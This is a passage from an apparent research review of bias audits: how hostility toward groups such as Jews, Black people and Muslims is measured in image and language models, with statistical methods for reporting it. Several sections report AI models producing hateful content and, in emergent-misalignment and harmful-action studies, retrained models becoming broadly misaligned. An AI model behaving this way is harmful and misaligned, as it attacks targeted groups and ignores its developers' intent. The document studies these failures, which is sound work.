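Measurement can also hide unevenness. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators would produce hateful scenes with animals or a toy character in place of people. The generators produced an image for 92.1% of requests, and annotators judged 95.9% of the images hateful. The table shows the results for two of the three tasks.

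| Group targeted | From text: hateful share of images | From text: hateful images per request | Editing: hateful share of images | Editing: hateful images per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asians | 99.2% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| Black people | 98.5% | 90.7% | 96.9% | 87.9% |
| Jews | 99.9% | 93.8% | 86.0% | 74.8% |
| Muslims | 100.0% | 95.9% | 95.1% | 92.4% |

When the systems worked from a text description, nearly every image was hateful whichever group it targeted, but the rate of hateful images per request varied by more than seven points between groups, mainly because the systems produced fewer images attacking Black people. The first column doesn't show this difference, so it might suggest that the systems treat the groups equally. When they edited existing pictures, the hateful share of images varied by 14 points.

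Differences between groups' rates shrink near the 100% ceiling. Suppose a model's odds of giving a hateful answer are twice as high for one group as for another. The first group's rate will be 67% if the second's is 50%, but only 99% if the second's is 98%.

The differences in the table do not show which group the systems protect best. Only four of the 35 text descriptions were about Jews, and only one of the 30 pictures used for editing was about Muslims. Chu and colleagues therefore present the group results as a description of their benchmark rather than a controlled comparison. They also caution that a missing image is not always a refusal.

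Judges also look more reliable when nearly every item gets the same label. The annotators initially agreed on 96.0% of the images, but two people who each called 95% of the images hateful at random would agree about 90% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure used for the agreement figures in *ModelCitizens*, corrects for chance and was only 0.562.

Floor effects cause the opposite problem in text audits. Gemma 2 9B's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 0.00%, so there was almost nothing to compare between groups. Yet the association audit found substantial antisemitic bias in a Gemma 2 model.

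### Disputed labels in the AE Studio test

After AE Studio published answers from its retrained GPT-4o online, some readers on the technology forum Hacker News objected to how the answers were labelled. One said that some answers filed under antisemitism only repeated the prompt or wished for everybody to get along, and suspected that a language model had sorted them. Another wrote that the wish to open a community centre was filed as "christian supremacy".

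These anonymous comments concern a few examples, and the readers did not count how often such errors occurred. The comments still matter because AE Studio's test is the main evidence that Jews receive the most hostility when a question names the group.

About four in five of the labels for Jews would have to be wrong, and all of those for Black people right, to eliminate the main result, the nearly fivefold gap between the two groups. If errors were equally common for both groups, the ratio would not change. Fewer errors could eliminate smaller gaps. The difference between Arabs at 10% and Muslims at 7% would disappear if three in ten of the labels for Arabs were wrong and all of those for Muslims were right.

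The company also reported that GPT-4o's answers were all positive before retraining. If the company labelled both sets of answers the same way, a judge that flagged any mention of Jews should have flagged some of the earlier answers too. The judge could still have mislabelled answers that only the retrained model gave, such as repetitions of the prompt.

### How far agreement between audits answers the objection

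The usual reply to the measurement view is that the same groups recur under different judges and methods. This reply is strong for Jews, who rank high in the free-choice, AE Studio and association audits. The association audit needed no judge to label the models' answers. Khorramrouz and Levy also found that replacing "Jews" with "Jewish people" did not significantly change their results, so the high refusal rate does not depend on that one word.

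Tel Aviv University describes a study of invented people with Jewish names. The raters never saw the word "Jewish", so the study also rules out a reaction to that word. But it is evidence only that a stereotype exists, not for a ranking of groups.

Hateful images that people post online provide some evidence against this view. To find scenes for their test, Chu and colleagues collected 792 images from 4chan's politics board without searching for any particular group. They kept the 35 that two annotators both considered clearly hateful, all of which targeted Asians, Black people, Jews or Muslims. These four groups are also among PaLM 2's ten most frequent targets, which suggests that auditors did not create the overlap by choosing the groups in advance. However, the selection favoured groups with familiar caricatures, because the annotators kept only images with a recognisable hateful scene.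 The ranking also differed from PaLM 2's, with 16 of the images targeting Black people and only four targeting Jews.

The bias that Suvarna and colleagues found does not fit the whole pattern either. Non-members tended to miss harm to Asians, yet Asians are on both free-choice lists. Muslims are also on both lists, although non-members did not clearly exaggerate or overlook harm to them.

Agreement between audits is weaker evidence when they share errors, and the free-choice and association audits have researchers and data in common. Judge models also learn from much of the same text as the models they judge, so several judges could miss the same coded insult.

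The reply is weaker for Black people and white people, whose ranks vary much more from audit to audit. Differences in measurement could account for much of this variation.

Detection errors are less likely to account for the fivefold gap between Jews and Black people. If missed hatred alone created the gap, a judge that caught every attack on Jews would have to miss 80% of the attacks on Black people. In Fasching and Lelkes's test, the average scores for Christians and "woke people" differed by a factor of about two at most, and the systems generally detected racial hatred more readily than most other kinds.

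## Evidence that separates the explanations

Much of the evidence so far fits more than one explanation. If a model seems to attack Jews often, it may have learned old accusations from its training text or adopted a Nazi character. It is also possible that a judge model too readily rates text as hostile when it contains the word "Jewish". The explanations make different predictions on four points, although some predictions are imprecise.

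| View | Does the ranking of groups exist before safety tuning? | Does different pretraining text change it? | Do companies' models share it? | What produces the hostility inside a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | yes | yes, if the number of mentions changes | yes, since web text overlaps | no clear prediction |
| Stereotypes | yes | yes, if the accusations change | yes, since web text overlaps | associations specific to each group |
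| Character | only once the character appears | yes, if the text contains different characters | yes, if they adopt the same character | one mechanism per character |
| Safety tuning | no, or in a different order | very little | only where companies use similar examples | protection learned group by group |
| Measurement | depends on the test | very little | yes under one audit, less so under another | no clear prediction |

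### Before and after safety tuning

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* tracks stereotypes across more than 780 saved versions of models, including OLMo 2, whose developers published versions from every stage of training. It uses two standard tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which contain pairs of sentences where one fits a stereotype. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50% means the model has no overall preference.

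In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the CrowS-Pairs bias score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was learning basic language skills. Post-training, the later stage that includes safety tuning, barely changed the overall score (59.8% before, 59.7% after), though the scores for each type of bias changed more.

| Type of bias | Pairs | Untrained model | Before post-training | After post-training |
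|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 65 | 52.3% | 72.3% | 70.8% |
| Social class | 190 | 47.4% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 43.1% | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| Gender | 320 | 56.9% | 62.2% | 65.6% |
| Age | 91 | 34.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Race or colour | 508 | 52.6% | 60.0% | 56.3% |
| Nationality | 216 | 38.4% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 28.0% | 48.4% | 40.9% |
| Religion | 111 | 20.7% | 43.2% | 44.1% |

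The figure for sexual orientation changed most during post-training, by 7.5 percentage points, but that was a net change of only seven pairs. Nationality rose by 4.6 points and race fell by 3.7. The order of the nine types stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This is good evidence that post-training neither creates the stereotypes nor greatly changes their order.

The scores are much weaker evidence about which groups a model attacks. "Religion" covers Jews, Muslims and every other faith, so its score could stay the same while bias against one group fell and bias against another rose. The order of the types may also reflect the test sentences. An untrained model has learned nothing about religion, yet it prefers the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the religion pairs, probably because of how the sentences split into tokens. Religion had the lowest score before post-training,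 but its score had risen 22.5 points from the untrained model's, slightly more than the score for disability had. On StereoSet, religion usually scores higher than race. The scores are therefore better for comparing stages of training than types of bias, as the measurement view would suggest.

The researchers also examined how three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, represent the groups internally. They first measured each model's preference for a stereotyped sentence, meaning the difference in average log-probability between the two versions. Next they added random noise to the model's representation of the group's name, which weakened the preference. They then put the original signal back at one point in the model and calculated

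share restored = (preference after restoring − preference with noise) ÷ (original preference − preference with noise).

In OLMo 2 before post-training, the gender preference was 0.241, and adding noise lowered it to 0.145. Restoring the signal in the first layer raised it to about 0.212, which reversed about 0.70 of the drop. The researchers then repeated the test with signals swapped between versions, putting the post-trained model's signal into the pretrained one and the reverse. In the first layer, the swap changed the share restored by at most 0.024, so the model seems to represent the names in nearly the same way before and after post-training.

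This supports the view that safety tuning suppresses associations without removing them. In all three families, the preference was strongest for gender, then profession, then race, both before and after post-training. However, the noise removed only about 40% of OLMo 2's gender preference. Some of the rest may be unrelated to the group, for example if the stereotyped word is more common than the alternative. The experiment measured preferences between prepared sentences, so it cannot show whether post-training changes which groups a model attacks when it writes freely.

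### Different training text

If the training text determines the ranking, different text should be able to change it. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* compares 25 models with the same design and training budget, trained on different collections of text. Across the six main collections, the overall StereoSet score ranged only from 59.35% to 61.92%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so these differences could easily be chance. Filtered and mixed versions raised the top of the range to 63.68%.

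An average can hide larger changes within one type of bias. Religion scores on StereoSet ranged from 58.2% to 69.6%, but this is weak evidence for an effect of the text, because the test has only 79 religion items and the range amounts to nine answers. The paper also reports on ten models that learned from identical text but differed in random starting values and data order. Their religion scores ranged from 60.8% to 69.6%.

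These ten models can be used to estimate how much of the variation is noise. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, in percentage points.

| Test and type of bias | 25 models, different text | 10 models, same text |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet: religion | 2.70 | 2.74 |
| StereoSet: race | 1.76 | 1.10 |
| StereoSet: gender | 1.65 | 1.36 |
| CrowS-Pairs: religion | 2.93 | 1.74 |
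| CrowS-Pairs: sexual orientation | 3.67 | 2.17 |
| CrowS-Pairs: gender | 2.76 | 1.31 |
| CrowS-Pairs: disability | 3.08 | 3.91 |
| CrowS-Pairs: race | 2.28 | 2.25 |

Changing the text had no visibly larger effect than changing the random start for disability and race on CrowS-Pairs, or for religion on StereoSet. It probably did affect the scores for gender and sexual orientation on CrowS-Pairs, where the spread was much larger. The comparison is rough because the ten models were smaller and belonged to a different family.

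Part of the order also stayed the same across all the collections of training text. On StereoSet, the highest race score among the 25 models was 61.75%, below the lowest scores for profession (62.22%) and gender (64.31%). This is at most weak evidence against the frequency and stereotype views, because the collections consist largely of English web text and nobody designed them to differ in how they describe particular groups. On both views, similar text should produce similar stereotypes. Ali and colleagues compared web text with Wikipedia, which are more distinct, and did find a difference in how negatively models completed sentences about groups.

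Another analysis in the paper separates the effects of frequency and stereotypes more directly. A model's bias still correlated with the word associations in its training text after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent in untrained models and consistently positive from the 2,000th step of training.

This evidence favours the stereotype view, but it is correlational. The test sentences also supply the groups, so frequency can have little effect on which group is targeted.

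Deliberately changing the training text gives stronger evidence about causes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models. One learned from ordinary text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. The researchers then tested the models on scenarios in which an AI must choose between a safe action and a harmful one.

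The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included text about well-behaved AI. The gap was still large after both received the same post-training. When the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9% respectively. A small amount of pretraining text can therefore have a lasting effect on behaviour.

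Changing the pretraining text did not protect the four models Tice and colleagues tested from emergent misalignment. They retrained the models on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice, and every model became broadly misaligned. No version of the pretraining text consistently led to better results. After the medical retraining, the model that had seen little discussion of AI wrote that men should make most decisions in society.

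This result is compatible with the character view, because the researchers changed only text about AI. All four models could still learn about Nazis, misogynists and internet trolls. If retraining makes a model act like a human villain, removing fiction about evil robots would not be enough to prevent it. The experiment also did not vary what the text said about Jews, women or any other group, or count which groups the misaligned models attacked. It shows that pretraining text can change a model's behaviour, but not whether text about groups determines which groups a model attacks.

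### Targets shared between companies

The free-choice audit of PaLM 2 and Mistral found that the two companies' models attacked mostly the same groups. Dutta and colleagues also found that Tulu and Mistral used similar words when they made an attack harsher. They suggest that this could be a case of outcome homogenisation.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use this term for the extent to which the same individuals or groups receive bad outcomes from every system they deal with. An applicant whom one company's software rejects might find a job elsewhere, but not if every company's software makes the same mistake. To measure this for groups, the researchers multiply the systems' failure rates for each group, average the results over the groups, and divide by the product of the overall failure rates:

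homogenisation = average over groups of (rate for system 1 × rate for system 2 × …) ÷ (overall rate for system 1 × overall rate for system 2 × …).

Suppose two models each give hostile answers 10% of the time, and half the questions concern group A and half group B. If both models are hostile in 18% of answers about A and 2% of those about B, the average of 0.18² and 0.02² is 0.0164. Dividing by 0.1² gives 1.64, which means the models tend to be hostile about the same group. If the second model's rates for A and B are swapped, the result is 0.36. If each model is equally hostile about both groups, the result is 1.

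Bommasani and colleagues propose that systems with shared components, such as training data, will fail the same people more often. They tested this with simple prediction models trained on US census and German credit records. Models trained on the same examples generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. But for racial groups, the ratio of observed shared failures to those expected if the models failed independently stayed close to 1. Building several systems on one pretrained model had mixed effects. In image tests, systems trained from scratch failed the same people most.

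Models trained on shared data therefore do not necessarily harm the same groups, at least in those prediction tasks. Harm can also fall on the same groups without any shared data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that hiring managers with the same prejudices may reject similar people without using any software. Similarly, two companies could train models on entirely different documents and find that both are hostile to the same groups, if writers everywhere repeat the same accusations.

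Language models also share errors that have nothing to do with hatred. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

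*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests overlapping training data and similar human-feedback training and architecture as possible causes. The correlations are less informative than they look because every model's error depends on the same outcome. Two programs that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned nothing.

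In audits that examine hostility, models differ less in which broad categories of people receive hostile output than in how those categories rank. Liu and colleagues found that four Chinese models often wrote more toxic text about groups defined by sexual orientation or physical appearance than about groups defined by education or wealth, but the exact categories and the size of the differences varied between models. Similarly, in the association audit, groups with high scores in Llama 2 tended to have low scores in Gemma.

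This is moderate evidence that the main targets come from widely available text and the culture behind it. It cannot separate frequency from stereotypes, since both come from that text. It also doesn't rule out safety tuning, because companies can share safety examples too, such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The reversals between models show that a company's choice of data or its later training accounts for some of the ranking, unless the differences are due to noise in the tests.

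### One mechanism or several

A model might use one mechanism to write hateful text about any group, or it might have learned hostility towards each group separately. Orgad, Wei and colleagues studied a broader version of this question in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) by disabling small parts of three models from the Llama and Qwen families.

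They collected harmful answers and estimated how much each weight, one of the model's internal numbers, contributed to them. The score for a weight *w* is

score = *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the negative logarithm of the harmful answer's probability and ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast *L* changes with the weight. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the answer less likely. If *w* is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, for example, the score is −0.1. Setting the weight to zero would raise *L* by about 0.1 and lower the answer's probability by about 10%. The researchers set the weights with the strongest negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

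Disabling 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights greatly reduced harmful answers. In a model with eight billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The changed models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful.

The test covered hate speech, malware, physical harm, adult content and privacy violations. Disabling the weights that supported answers about malware also substantially reduced hate speech. This is strong evidence that hate speech relies partly on the same weights as other harmful answers, because the researchers changed the model and observed the result.

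The researchers did not divide hate speech by target, so they did not test whether hostility towards Jews and hostility towards women depend on the same weights. The scoring was also better suited to assessing dangerous instructions than insults, because an answer scored highly only if it gave specific information relevant to the request.

A shared mechanism would not explain the ranking by itself, because multiplying every group's *s* by the same number in the earlier product *f* × *h* × *s* changes total hostility but not any group's target share. The ranking would have to come from something that differs between groups, such as the accusations a model has learned about them. If the mechanism is shared, disabling its weights should reduce attacks on every group by about the same proportion. If attacks on Jews fell by 90% and attacks on women by only 20%, the mechanism would be at least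 partly specific to particular groups.

Orgad and colleagues also found that, in models with alignment training, the weights for harmful answers were easier to separate from those for ordinary abilities. In the OLMo 3 family, a separation that went beyond refusal first appeared when the model began learning from preferences between answers. Alignment training therefore does more than hide what pretraining taught, although retraining on harmful examples largely restored what the researchers had disabled.

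Emergent misalignment seems to depend on different weights from the ones for harmful answers. Disabling the weights for harmful answers did not prevent it, but disabling another small set before retraining reduced it. Disabling that second set often worked across medical, financial and sports advice, which fits both the character view's idea of a common switch and the discovery of persona features in GPT-4o.

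The PaLM 2 audit used requests for toxic text, whereas AE Studio asked neutral questions after retraining GPT-4o in a way that made it broadly misaligned. If requested and unrequested hostility depend on different weights, they may also have different targets. This could be one reason why Black people were frequent targets of PaLM 2 but not of the retrained GPT-4o. Nobody has compared the targets of both kinds in one model.

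### An experiment with matched groups

A decisive test would need groups that the training text mentions equally often but describes with different degrees of hostility. Existing groups are only rough matches. Turks and Argentinians, for example, appear in similar numbers of sentences in BERT's training text, and those sentences differ in average positivity. But the groups also differ in history, religion and the kinds of news written about them.

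Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing groups and adding text about them to a model's pretraining data. Groups A and B would have equal numbers of mentions but different stereotype densities. A third group, C, would have A's density but fewer mentions. The hostile passages would differ only in the group's name. The table shows the share of attacks that three simple theories predict each group would receive if the model attacked only these groups.

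| Group | Mentions | Hostile share of mentions | If only frequency matters | If only density matters | If both matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 4% | 44% | 44% | 67% |
| B | 100,000 | 1% | 44% | 11% | 17% |
| C | 25,000 | 4% | 11% | 44% | 17% |

Comparing A and B would show whether density matters when frequency is equal, and comparing A and C would show whether frequency matters when density is equal. The researchers would measure target shares by letting the model choose whom to attack, and hostility rates by naming each group in turn. If frequency mainly makes a group available as a target, the model should attack A more often than C when it chooses the target, but its hostility rates should be similar for both when prompts name them.

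The researchers would take these measurements before safety tuning, then tune several copies of the model with safety examples that protect A in some copies, B in others, and all three groups equally in the rest. If gaps in tuning decide the ranking, the least protected group should become the main target. If tuning only suppresses what the model has learned, the original ranking should return once the researchers weaken the tuning, for instance by retraining the copies on insecure code. Tuned models may produce too little hostile text to rank the groups, so the researchers would also need to measure the probability the model assigns to each name in a hostile sentence.

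Researchers could use other copies to test the remaining two views. They could attribute the hostile passages about A to one recognisable type of writer and those about B to another, then see whether eliciting each character changes which group the model targets. They could also swap the three groups' names between copies. A judge that reacts to one name would then favour a different group in each copy, and the error would largely cancel out.

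All the copies should come from one model family, so that differences in design do not affect the comparison. Each condition would need several training runs with different random starts, since bias scores can vary by many points even when the training text is identical. With 400 hostile answers per run, the margin of error for a share of 44% would be about five points, small enough to distinguish 44% from 67%.

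Testing this need not take a prohibitive amount of computing time. Tice and colleagues spent about 20,000 hours of computing time on high-end Nvidia chips for each full run, which covered 550 billion tokens. But they also changed a model's behaviour by adding only one billion tokens at the end of pretraining, half of them from invented documents. At the same speed, that would take less than 100 hours of computing time.

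Using invented groups would avoid producing new hateful text about real people, but a few thousand artificial passages cannot reproduce centuries of antisemitic writing, or the books that record and condemn it. The experiment could show what can cause uneven hostility. To find out what caused it for Jews or Muslims, researchers would also have to compare real groups in a model whose training text is public. They would need to choose groups mentioned about equally often in that text, as closely as possible, and measure the density of stereotypes about each group before looking at the model's output.

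## How an audit should report uneven targeting

An audit should include everything readers need to check its claims about uneven targeting, including rates, counts and margins of error, because news reports may omit them. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on AE Studio's test of the retrained GPT-4o, wrote that the model targeted Jews the most of the groups tested, but gave none of these figures. It also called Llama the worst of the open-source models in another test, although Llama was the only open-source model in that test.

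### What to report

| What the report should state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The quantity measured | "Targeted" could refer to target share, hostility rate or refusal rate, which can rank groups differently |
| The full list of groups, and how the auditor chose it | A group missing from the list cannot appear in the results |
| The number of prompts for each group | Chance moves a rate much more when there are few prompts |
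| Counts as well as rates | "Five times as often" may mean 50 answers against ten, or five against one |
| Severity levels | One group may receive the most insults and another the most calls for violence |
| The judge's error rate for each group | A judge that misses hatred of one group makes that group look safer |
| Refusals and over-refusals | A low hostility rate may come from a model that refuses to discuss the group at all |
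| Model version, settings and date | Developers change their models often, and a change of settings can alter the results |
| Language | A chatbot may treat the same group differently in another language |

Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, show why it is useful to explain how a list of groups was compiled. They had seven models complete partial questions about 171 groups. They took the list from their earlier study of search engines, for which they had combined two existing lists, removed colloquial names and arranged the rest to match the groups that Google's moderation policy protects. Because they explain this, readers can see that the list has no category for disability, although Google's policy covers it. Readers can also spot a small discrepancy, since the 4,176 responses reported for each model do not divide evenly among 171 groups.

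Their results also show why an audit should report counts with a denominator. The table compares the number of toxic responses in four categories with the number of groups in each.

| Category | Toxic responses | Groups listed | Toxic responses per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peoples and ethnicities | 75 | 49 | 1.5 |
| Nationalities | 30 | 47 | 0.6 |
| Gender | 17 | 23 | 0.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |

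Sexual orientation ranks last by total count but nearly first by count per group. Totals that combine several models can also mislead. Without a safety instruction, Falcon produced 162 of the 188 toxic responses, so the combined total mostly reflects one model.

Refusals need the same checks as hostile answers. Leidinger and Rogers identified them by searching for stock phrases at the start of a response and, separately, by using a classifier. The two methods agreed on 77% of responses. For Falcon, the search found no refusals and the classifier found 29%, perhaps because Falcon often wrote a stereotype first and apologised afterwards. For Mistral, the search found 62% and the classifier 37%. Refusal labels were much more reliable in the audits by Khorramrouz and Levy and by Al Hasan and Biswas, but auditors cannot assume their own labels are reliable without checking.

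An audit should report how its prompts were formatted as well as which model it tested. Leidinger and Rogers repeated their test without the chat template, the formatting that marks which words come from the user. Llama 2's toxic responses rose from one to 136, and Starling's from none to 155. Falcon's fell from 162 to 90, but its developers had not trained it with such a template. Two auditors could therefore test the same version of Llama 2 and reach opposite conclusions about whether it was safe.

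Al Hasan and Biswas report much of the information on the checklist. They give the number of ToxiGen prompts about each group, from 15,499 for physical disability to 20,945 for LGBTQ people, and each model's harmful compliance rate for each group. Readers can therefore check the claim that models protect disabled people least. But they publish margins of error only for each model as a whole, so readers have to calculate the margins for individual groups.

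### How precise a ratio is

Suppose a model gives hostile answers to 50 of 1,000 prompts about group A and 10 of 1,000 about group B. The rates are 5% and 1%, a ratio of 5. If the auditor repeated the test with new prompts of the same kind, the counts would change somewhat. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true ratio, calculated by a method that captures the true ratio in about 95 of 100 such tests.

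The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of hostile answers, and *m* and *n* the numbers of prompts, the standard error of the logarithm is

SE = √(1/*a* − 1/*m* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*).

The standard error (SE) of the log ratio is √(0.02 − 0.001 + 0.1 − 0.001), or about 0.34. The lower end of the interval is the ratio divided by *e*^(1.96 × SE), which is about 1.96, and the upper end is the ratio multiplied by the same number.

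| Prompts per group | Hostile answers about A | Hostile answers about B | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 5 | about 2.6 to 9.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 5 | about 0.6 to 42 |

Two audits could both report that a model attacks group A five times as often as group B. If the first used 1,000 prompts per group, the model very probably does attack A more often, though perhaps only two and a half times as often. If the second used 100 per group, its result is compatible with a model that attacks B more often.

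Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller count. If the rates stayed the same, another 1,000 prompts about B would narrow the first interval to about 3.0 to 8.4, while another 1,000 about A would narrow it only to about 2.6 to 9.5. An auditor with a limited budget should spend it on groups that seldom receive hostile answers. If an audit finds no hostile answers about a group in 100 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and a ratio that divides by that group's observed rate is undefined.

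The calculation assumes that every answer is independent. Many audits instead ask a few questions many times, and answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. If an auditor asks each question *k* times and the correlation between answers to the same question is *r*, the effective number of answers is roughly

number of answers ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

If an audit asks 20 questions 50 times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 170 independent ones. An auditor should therefore report the number of different questions as well as the number of answers. For a retrained model, the number of separate retraining runs matters for the same reason.

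### Testing many groups

An audit of ten groups allows 45 pairwise comparisons. If the model treats all ten groups alike and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor should expect about two false alarms. The problem is worse if the auditor compares the highest group with the lowest after seeing the results. Suppose a model is hostile in exactly 2% of answers about each of ten groups, and the auditor asks 1,000 questions about each. The highest count will typically be about 27 and the lowest about 13 or 14, so the auditor could wrongly report that the model is hostile about one group twice as often as another.

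The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. With 45 comparisons, the threshold falls from 5% to about 0.11%. The interval for the ratio of 5 in the larger audit then widens to about 1.6–15, which still supports the claim that the model attacks A more.

This correction makes real differences easy to miss when there are many groups. The 41 groups in Khorramrouz and Levy's study, for example, allow 820 comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × its position ÷ *m*. The auditor then treats the difference in that comparison, and in every one before it, as real. Under standard assumptions, no more than about 5% of the accepted differences should be false on average. This suits an audit meant to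 identify groups for further study. An auditor who wants to test a single claim, such as that a model attacks Jews more than Christians, can avoid most of the problem by naming that comparison before collecting answers.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a published difference inconclusive. In Al Hasan and Biswas's figures, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.20% of harmful prompts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims, which is also a ratio of 5. If half the prompts about each group were harmful, those rates represent about 19 answers about women and four about Muslims, and the interval for the ratio is about 1.7 to 15. But these are the highest and lowest rates among 13 groups, which can be paired in 78 ways. With a Bonferroni correction for 78 comparisons, the interval widens to about 0.8 to 33 and no longer rules out equal treatment, a ratio of 1.

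A single test of all 13 groups together gives a clearer result. On the same assumption, differences as large as Llama's would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 audits. The model's rates therefore differ between groups, but the data are not enough to establish that the gap between women and Muslims in particular is real. A report should give both results.

### A single score for unevenness

Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues summarise each model's unevenness in one number, the KL-Bias score. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. If *p* is a group's share and there are *n* groups, the score is

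sum over all groups of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ (1/*n*)).

They apply it to their association scores, but it works for target shares too. Suppose four groups receive 55%, 25%, 15% and 5% of a model's attacks.

| Group | Share (*p*) | *p* ÷ (1/4) | *p* × ln(*p* ÷ (1/4)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 2.2 | 0.434 |
| B | 25% | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 15% | 0.6 | −0.077 |
| D | 5% | 0.2 | −0.080 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.277 |

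The score is about 0.28. It would be zero if the shares were equal, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if all the hostile output targeted one group.

If A and D swap places, so that D receives 55% of the attacks and A receives 5%, the score is still 0.28 because the same four numbers go into the sum. A developer could therefore release a new version that mainly attacks a different group without changing the score. Llama 2 and Gemma had comparable scores even though they ranked the groups very differently, so the score cannot replace a table of results for each group.

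The score also doesn't measure how much hostility there is. A model that attacks every group in 20% of its answers scores zero, while a model that produces one hostile sentence in a million answers gets the maximum score, because all of its hostility falls on one group.

Comparing scores between audits is difficult because the maximum rises with the number of groups, from 1.39 for four to 2.30 for ten and 3.00 for 20. The association scores also have a much lower maximum than the ln *n* that Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues give. Because of the limits on the averages, the most uneven result possible with ten groups gives a KL-Bias score of about 0.12. A model with a score of 0.10 might look almost unbiased next to a maximum of 2.30, although it would be close to the most biased result the method can produce.

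The score is more useful for comparing models on the same test. The five models' scores on the two sets of sentences correlated at 0.90. Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword their instructions in four ways and found little change in the scores, though this check covered only ten sentences.

### Equal shares and other baselines

The KL-Bias score treats equal shares as the unbiased result. Many people would find this natural, since no group deserves more abuse than another. This baseline also requires no outside data, so an auditor cannot choose figures that favour a particular conclusion.

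When a model chooses its own targets, however, each group's equal share, like its rank, depends on how finely the auditor divides people. On a list of Asians and Jews, splitting Asians into three nationalities would cut the expected share for Jews from a half to a quarter. Taken literally, equal shares would mean that a model attacks Sorbs, a minority of some tens of thousands of people, as often as women. For measures of association, equal scores across groups may even be a mistake, as the test with the word "Holocaust" illustrates.

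The general form of the score allows other baselines:

sum over all groups of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*),

where *q* is the share that the auditor would expect each group to receive.

One option is to set *q* to a group's share of the population. This measures hostility per member of a group, so it can show when a small community bears a heavy burden. Suppose Jews and women each receive 20% of a model's attacks. Jews make up about 2% of the US population, so their share of the attacks is ten times their share of the population, while women's share of the attacks is well below their share of the population. But a chatbot has users all over the world, and Jews make up about 0.2% of the world's population, so using that figure would raise their ratio from ten to about 100. A population baseline would also count a model as fair to women if it aimed half of its abuse at them.

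Another option is to compare each group's share of attacks with its share of mentions in the training text. This would show whether a model attacks some groups more than their frequency alone would predict. In the reconstruction of BERT's training text, mentions of Christians, Muslims and Jews split 65%, 28% and 7%. A model that divided its attacks equally among the three would score zero against equal shares but about 0.36 against mentions, because Jews would receive nearly five times their expected share.

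This baseline helps explain a pattern, but it is a poor standard of fairness. A model that attacked Christians most because people write about them most would get a perfect score. A developer could also use the baseline to excuse the attacks, arguing that the model only reproduces its training text. An outside auditor would usually have to guess the shares from another collection of text.

When an audit names each group equally often, equal hostility rates are the most reasonable baseline, because the model has the same number of opportunities to be hostile to each group. No baseline is clearly right for free-choice audits, so the auditor should publish the raw shares and state which baseline any summary score uses. Comparing these shares with mentions can then help test explanations without defining what counts as fair. With any baseline, the report should also give total hostility, because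 a model can reach equal shares by becoming more hostile towards groups it previously did not target.

### Audits of a single group

Some of the most widely reported audits concern only Jews. ADL's *Generating Hate* (2025) describes one that Senkfor's review included. Four models rated their agreement with 86 statements on a four-point scale, on which a higher score meant less bias. Each model rated every statement 100 times. Five categories of statements covered Jews, Israel, the war in Gaza, conspiracy theories about Jews and Israel, and conspiracy theories about the Holocaust. A sixth contained conspiracy theories unrelated to Jews, for comparison.

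In one pair of statements ADL compared, the models rejected the claim that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, but every model except GPT showed significant bias when the statement blamed "the Jews" instead. A government is not an ethnic or religious group, so to learn whether the models treat Jews differently from other peoples, ADL would also have had to ask about Catholics, Hindus or Saudis.

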